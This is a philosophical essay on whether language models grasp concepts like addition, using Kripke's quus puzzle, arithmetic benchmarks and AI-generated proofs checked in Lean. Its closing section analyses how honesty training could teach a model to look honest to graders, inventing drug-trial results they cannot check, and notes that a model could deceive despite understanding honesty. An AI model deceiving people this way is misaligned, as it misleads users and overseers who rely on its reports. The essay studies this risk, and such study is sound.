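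Running a program helps even more. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) told leading models of 2025 to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It still made occasional mistakes because it didn't use the code or copied the result wrongly. Handing a sum to a program shows that a model can choose the right program, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model can add.

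### Addition in an unfamiliar notation

A test can also differ from the training data without using longer numbers. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, replaced the ten digits with letters. In one version, 68 + 57 becomes er + vy, and the right answer is dav. The instructions included the sum of every pair of letters, the method for carrying, and two worked examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8 per cent of the ordinary sums right, but only 7.5 per cent of the sums in letters.

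Yan and colleagues conclude that models match patterns of familiar digits and have no robust grasp of the rule. They report in their summary that accuracy fell to 7.5 per cent or less, but their full results include several higher scores, such as 56.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned in writing. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

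The results are good evidence that the older models' skill depended on ordinary digits. These models may still have been adding when they used ordinary digits, just as someone who can't add in Roman numerals may still mean addition by "plus". But the models had the table of letters, and a person with that table, a pencil and plenty of time could presumably work out er + vy. Explaining the rule for ordinary sums didn't help either. When the researchers added instructions and worked examples to the question, the smaller models they tested usually did worse.

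### Slips and different rules

People also fail at long sums, especially without paper. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare models to a student who can't solve a problem in her head but can with pen and paper. They distinguish competence, the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, from performance, which is how well a system actually does. A model that has to answer immediately may fail because it has no room to calculate. They add that a model can be competent at addition even if no human uses its method, provided the method is general, unlike a giant table of memorised sums.

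*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It holds that a model with 95 per cent accuracy on addition hasn't learned it at all, because a child who understands addition doesn't occasionally calculate that 2 + 2 = 5. But the child would occasionally get a 40-digit sum wrong, and her teacher would call it a slip. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the double standard of counting mistakes against a model's competence but not against a person's.

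Still, some failures do come from a different rule, as when Smith, who never carries, says that 19 + 19 is 28. Repeating the question is one way to tell these failures from slips, because a slip usually comes and goes. Yan and colleagues asked models for sums in both orders, such as 68 + 57 and 57 + 68, ten times each. Qwen2.5-72B got one order right and the other wrong on at least half the tries in 812 of 50,000 pairs, but on all ten tries in only 25 pairs. Most of these mismatches were therefore unstable, as slips are. The 25 stable ones look more like the output of a function other than addition, since the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

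Language models write numbers from left to right, so without written working they have to choose the first digit of an answer before they reach the columns on the right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models deal with this by looking one column ahead for a carry. That usually works, but it fails for 246 + 157. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to only 9, so there seems to be nothing to carry into the hundreds. But the units, 6 and 7, add up to 13, and carrying the 1 brings the tens to 10, so a 1 also carries into the hundreds and the answer is 403. A model that always looked exactly one column ahead would compute a quus-like function, which agrees with addition except when a carry depends on columns further to the right.

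Bie and colleagues found a related weakness in larger models. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors began where a column added up to exactly 9 and the model carried anyway, or added up to exactly 10 and it didn't carry. Among such columns, the errors seemed largely random, as if the model had a fixed chance of going wrong at each one. Similarly, a person copying out a long text is most likely to go wrong at the difficult words, though she spells most of them correctly.

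Most of GPT-5's errors came from misaligning the two numbers. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and any left over form a shorter group. Yan and colleagues also found that some models did worse on numbers of 4 to 6 digits than on numbers of 8 to 10, and inferred that these models had no single rule for all lengths. But a model that used one rule throughout could also score unevenly if it read numbers of some lengths less reliably.

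A final test is whether easier conditions help. *LEAD* (2026) reports that models carry out long calculations more reliably when given each step in isolation. This suggests that they can do the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Smith, by contrast, would not do better with more paper and time.

These tests can separate stable answers from unstable ones, and failures of method from failures of memory. They don't solve the error problem, and neither does the definition of competence, which relies on a standard and ideal conditions without justifying them.

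### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Barman and colleagues propose looking instead at how a model's accuracy changes as the numbers get longer. If the model has acquired the rule for addition, they expect its accuracy to hold up, or to decline gradually because of limits such as memory. If it has only learned regularities in its training data, they expect its accuracy to collapse suddenly.

To apply this criterion, we need to know how quickly slips alone would lower accuracy. If a model gets each step right with probability p, makes independent mistakes and never corrects them, it gets t steps right with probability pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues point out that small improvements in p make a large difference to how many steps a model can complete. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps correctly. At 99.9 per cent, it has an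 even chance of completing about 693.

By this measure, Qwen3-32B didn't collapse on the recursive test. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many steps as a 5-digit one, so if errors at each step are independent, a model that gets 90 per cent of 5-digit sums right should get about 48 per cent (0.9⁷) of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B got 39 per cent, and with only 100 sums of each length, the difference could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 70B should have got about 25 per cent but got none, a steeper decline than independent errors would explain.

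The same study contains much clearer failures. After training on sums of numbers with up to 30 digits, Lucie-7B got 98.6 per cent of new sums in that range right, but only 13.6 per cent when the numbers had 31 or 32 digits and 2.3 per cent when they had 33 or 34. Ordinary slips can't explain this drop, because two extra columns should have made hardly any difference. The model must have learned something tied to the lengths it trained on.

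But the model hadn't necessarily learned a quus-like rule. It may have been unable to keep track of numbers longer than any in its training. Barman and colleagues concede that their tests don't fully separate the ability to represent longer numbers from the ability to add them. Trouble lining up the digits would also explain why another of their models did better on longer numbers when it was given signals showing which digits belonged together.

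Accuracy can also drop suddenly without any such boundary. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave leading models repetitive tasks without tools, including addition and replacing each letter in a string with the next one. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster than it would if mistakes were independent. The researchers suggest that mistakes interact, but say the mechanism is unknown. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise finds that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely.

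In some models, part of the cause may be a tendency to continue their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the earlier turns of a conversation and found that models then made more errors. They suggest this is because training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way. Some faulty function fits a record with mistakes better than addition does, so a model that makes more mistakes is in a sense going on in the same way. Models that reasoned in writing were not affected.

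The sharpest drop in accuracy comes from a token limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 18 of 20 sums right at 300 digits but only 2 of 20 at 1,000. In 17 of the 18 failures at 1,000 digits, it ran out of tokens. These 17 failures don't show that the model was following a different rule, just as running out of paper wouldn't show that a person was.

A gradual decline in accuracy does not show that a system has the right rule either. If Smith adds numbers with random digits, the two digits in a column come to less than 10 in 55 of 100 cases, and he gets a sum right only if this happens in every column. He will therefore get about 55 per cent of one-digit sums right, 30 per cent of two-digit sums, 17 per cent of three-digit sums and 5 per cent of five-digit sums. Independent slips would produce exactly the same smooth decline, but Smith makes no slips in applying his rule.

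The steepness of a decline is weak evidence either way. The location of the drop and the wrong answers themselves are more useful. A drop just past the longest numbers in the training data suggests training as the cause, while one where the tokens run out suggests a lack of space. If the wrong answers beyond the drop fitted some other function, as 5 fits quus, that would be a reason to think the model had a different rule. An exact-match score can't be used to check this, because it counts every wrong answer alike.

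### Would a perfect score answer the sceptic?

Finite tests can sometimes guarantee infinitely many correct answers. Mohsenvand trained a small model to add one column at a time. For each column, the model receives only two digits and any carry, and an ordinary program then moves it on to the next. Including blanks, there are only 242 possible inputs for a column. The model gets all of them right, and Mohsenvand proved that it therefore gets every sum right, whatever the length, provided that the program and the hardware work properly. This is an exception to the claim that success on finitely many cases never settles the rest, but the guarantee depends on knowing how the system works as well as how it scored.

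Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can guarantee that a model will extend a rule correctly if each step can depend on all the earlier ones, as it can when a model reasons in writing. For any such set, some possible model passes every test and then fails on a longer problem. That model is effectively a quus machine, but its existence doesn't make it likely that any actual model is like this.

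Kripke's sceptic could accept the guarantee, because it shows only what the small model will answer if nothing malfunctions. Mohsenvand's table of 242 correct responses is a table for addition because Mohsenvand wanted the model to add. The proof would have worked just as well if the model had passed a similar test for a quus-like function.

A poor score doesn't help the sceptic either. Barman and colleagues write that the accuracy of a model without the rule will collapse on longer numbers "as the plus/quus problem predicts", but no prediction about scores follows from the puzzle. Children also learn from a finite number of examples, so if that were a reason to expect models to fail, we should expect children to fail too. The sceptic can also describe a model that breaks down after 30 digits as computing some other function perfectly, and can say the same of a calculator that wears out.

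Barman and colleagues suggest that abstraction and recursion allow finite experience to support a general rule. These abilities may well explain how people and models handle new cases, but they don't answer the sceptic. A model that writes (a − b − c) × d has used a minus sign, and the recursive rule is to add two digits and continue until none are left. A sceptic who can reinterpret "count" as "quount" can also reinterpret the minus sign, "add" and "until none are left".

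## Can a good record justify trusting that a machine shares our concepts?

Even if there are facts about which concepts a person or a machine has, we would still need evidence about them, and the most obvious evidence about a machine is its record. Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that no record, however good, would justify relying on a language model's proofs as mathematicians rely on their own.

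### Line 1389

Tanswell and Berg imagine future models that pass any reliability test mathematicians set. Such a model would still have learned from finitely many examples, and it may have extended them in a way that nobody intended. For example, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. People could watch it get 2 + 2 right thousands of times without discovering this. It could have a similar quirk in how it uses a definition or a rule of inference.

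They use "concept" in a weaker sense than Kripke's puzzle requires. For them, a model's concept is the pattern in how it actually generalizes from its training, whether or not anything makes that pattern correct. They are willing to assume that models don't follow rules. If a random number generator happens to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, its output fits the rule "add 2", but that gives us no reason to expect 16 next. Their question is therefore about what a model will do, and is closer to Hume's problem than to Kripke's.

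Tanswell and Berg also distinguish mathematical justification from very good evidence. An expert's word can make it reasonable to believe a theorem, but it isn't a proof. The Miller–Rabin test is a quick way to check whether a large number is prime. A number that isn't prime passes one round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing twenty independent rounds is less than one in a trillion. Mathematicians still don't count passing as a proof, and Tanswell and Berg think a reliable model's word is likewise very good evidence but not mathematical justification.

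Tanswell and Berg are right that a record is not a proof, and the comparison with Miller–Rabin overstates the evidence for the model. Mathematicians have proved that the test's error bound holds for every number that isn't prime, whereas a record supports only an estimate. If a model has produced 10,000 correct proofs and no faulty ones, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for proofs like those in the sample. If none of them had 1389 lines, the estimate doesn't cover proofs of that length.

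### Are people more predictable?

Human mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples, so the parity problem seems to arise for them too. Tanswell and Berg answer that people have similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows that deviant concepts are rare among them and easy to correct. Models are more like an alien intelligence, and we already know that they respond in strange and arbitrary ways. Tanswell and Berg call their argument targeted, not sceptical, because it relies on reasons to expect this kind of error from this kind of machine. A sceptical argument would rely on the mere possibility of error, which threatens all mathematical knowledge.

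This reply is better than most because it points to a difference between people and models that bears on the evidence. But quus adds little to it. Quus-like functions show that deviation is possible, and it is equally possible for people. The reason to expect deviation from models is their past behaviour, and that record can improve. Tanswell and Berg say that their argument does not depend on models staying unreliable. Yet if a model passed every test for years, its behaviour would no longer be a reason to expect strange deviations from it.

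A model would still differ from us in biology and culture, which is a reason to require a longer and more varied record from it than from a colleague. But its record deserves some weight, since our long experience of human agreement is also a finite record.

The claim that models deviate unpredictably is also weaker than it was. Many of the failures that Tanswell and Berg describe come from early models, which could prove that the square root of 2 is irrational but often failed with the square root of 3. By late 2026, leading models could add hundred-digit numbers almost without error. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error. The papers may contain other errors that nobody has found.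 But a sign error is a common human mistake, unlike giving 5 for 2 + 2 on one particular line.

### Proofs that don't depend on who wrote them

Three results from 2026 show how mathematicians can accept a machine's work without relying on its record.

The first concerns a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If we place n points on a plane, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs is always less than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for one fixed positive ε.

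*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians published a paper verifying the argument on the day OpenAI announced it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give their own complete proof, which is simpler than the model's and somewhat more general. In their version, ε can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Anyone who distrusts the model can read this proof instead of the model's.

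Their work is also evidence about the model's concepts. They couldn't tell why it had made one technical choice when a simpler option was available, but the choice worked. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that another AI system, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, independently arrived at the same central approach. Both models presumably learned from much the same mathematical literature, but they would be unlikely to reach the same approach if each extended its training arbitrarily.

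Tanswell and Berg doubt that people can check such proofs in general. They use Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the thinking and a person watches for mistakes. People are bad at spotting mistakes this way, especially when mistakes are rare. Mathematicians know where their colleagues tend to go wrong, but a model's mistake could be anywhere, in prose that sounds authoritative. Nine leading mathematicians could overcome these difficulties for one famous problem, but giving 722 papers the same attention would be much harder.

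The second result takes far less effort to check. A polynomial map in three dimensions sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains that if the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near any given point. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if the determinant is also the same everywhere, another polynomial map will undo the whole map.

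In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample and credited the AI system Fable with constructing it. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives its three coordinates:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the single point (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. For the second of these points, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the coordinates are:

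f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The other two points are just as easy to check, and the determinant is tedious but not hard. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) notes that one can check the whole refutation by hand. Readers do the multiplication themselves, so it doesn't matter what Fable means by multiplication, if it means anything.

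### Seventeen million lines

No person could check the third result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in this way. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function, closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero. Alpöge released the proof, made with Anthropic's Claude, on 20 November 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that there was no version for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

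Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs, written independently in different programming languages, had accepted the result. Two of these programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.

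If the proof had used 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1389, the checkers would have rejected it. A model with a deviant concept would therefore tend to produce failed proofs rather than false theorems. Mathematicians only have to trust the checkers, which do a much simpler job than the model.

The sceptic can suppose that a checker is quus-like too, and goes wrong only after its ten-millionth line. A more ordinary version of this worry is realistic. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. Using several independent checkers is a good defence, because the same mistake would have to get past all of them. They could still share a mistake, as nine human readers could.

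Tanswell and Berg hold that involving a machine changes the kind of justification we get, because someone can subvert a machine. Nobody can survey the new proof's 17 million lines, but as they acknowledge, no single person can survey the traditional proof of the classification of finite simple groups either. That proof runs to thousands of pages, and mathematicians widely accept the theorem. The new proof lacks an explanation that people can follow, which is a serious shortcoming but not a reason to doubt the theorem it proves.

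### Who checks the statement?

A proof checker such as Lean establishes that a proof proves the formal statement in the code, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Tanswell and Berg raise this problem for autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into formal code. Lean may reject a translated proof because of an error in the translation rather than in the original, or accept one because the model has turned the theorem into something trivial.

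When they wrote, reliable autoformalisation seemed a long way off. Hales now calls it a practical reality, and reports that Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. The problem remains despite this speed, but it is smaller than it looks, because only the statement and the definitions it relies on have to match their informal versions. Any formal proof that passes the check is good enough, even if it matches nobody's informal proof.

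Even a short theorem can be stated incorrectly. The Xena post gives a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which says that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept no proof of it, but the opposite mistake could turn a hard theorem into a statement that is trivially true.

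If an AI-written file defined "+" as quus, Lean would correctly check theorems about quus, and they would look like theorems about addition. But a person could find the cut-off by reading the definition, because it is written out, unlike whatever a network has learned. Kripke's sceptic would ask what that person means by the words in the definition, but he could ask the same about any mathematics.

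Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

Other cases are less secure. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The Xena post explains that the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, since omitting or misdescribing a group would probably make the theorem false. This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the statement is the intended one.

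For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't attempt the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly is likely to cause lasting damage. Definitions that nobody has read could cause such damage, because later theorems would inherit any mistakes in them.

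### Harm and honesty

A proof checker can't settle whether an answer is honest or an action harmful. But developers train models to be honest and to avoid harm, so they need to know whether a model applies the words "honest" and "harmful" as people do. This is part of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Tanswell and Berg say their own problem is similar.

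Suppose developers reward a model for answers that human graders judge honest. The table compares three standards the model might learn.

| Answer | Says nothing false | Doesn't mislead | Looks honest to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of a drug trial | honest | honest | honest |
| An invented trial that the grader spots | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest |
| True statements that hide a failed trial, which the grader misses | honest | dishonest | honest |
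| An invented trial that the grader can't check | dishonest | dishonest | honest |

If the training included only the first two kinds of answer, a perfect record would fit all three standards. If it also included the last kind, the graders would have marked some inventions as honest. The third standard would then fit their marks best, as addition without carrying fits Smith's sums.

These rivals are more worrying than the one about line 1389, because we can't dismiss them as contrived and because the training encourages the model to learn the wrong one. But testers can tell them apart by asking about trials whose results they know and an ordinary grader wouldn't, and seeing whether the model invents an answer. A few tests like this are better evidence than thousands of further answers of the first kind, because the value of a record depends much more on which plausible rivals it rules out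 than on its length.

Some philosophers have applied Wittgenstein's remarks on rules to alignment. They start from the regress of interpretations. If a developer tells a model to do no harm but allows necessary surgery, the model still has to work out what counts as "necessary". People mostly apply such words the same way because they share training and a culture. These philosophers conclude that developers should rely less on adding exceptions and more on showing models how people with different backgrounds apply an instruction in many situations, then giving feedback on the models' attempts.

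This is sensible advice, but examples are as finite as instructions, and they help least in new situations. Suppose a widow asks a model to write to her as her late husband would have. People may disagree about whether this is dishonest, and there may be no settled use of "dishonest" for the model to get wrong. Tanswell and Berg's case for trusting people rests on the wide agreement among mathematicians. People agree much less about harm and honesty, so a model that disagrees with one person about them has not necessarily learned a deviant concept.

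The approach also tends to contrast flexible people with machines that follow rules mechanically. In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson also draw on Wittgenstein, but they put people and ordinary AI systems in the same computational class and illustrate how to encode moral rules. The contrast describes language models poorly, because their answers vary with the context in ways that nobody wrote down as rules.

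A more basic objection is that a model can be misaligned without misunderstanding our concepts. A good liar knows what honesty is. A model could sort examples into honest and dishonest as people do, and still deceive someone when it has a task to complete. Its sorting record would be good evidence that it shares our concept of honesty, but not that it will act honestly.
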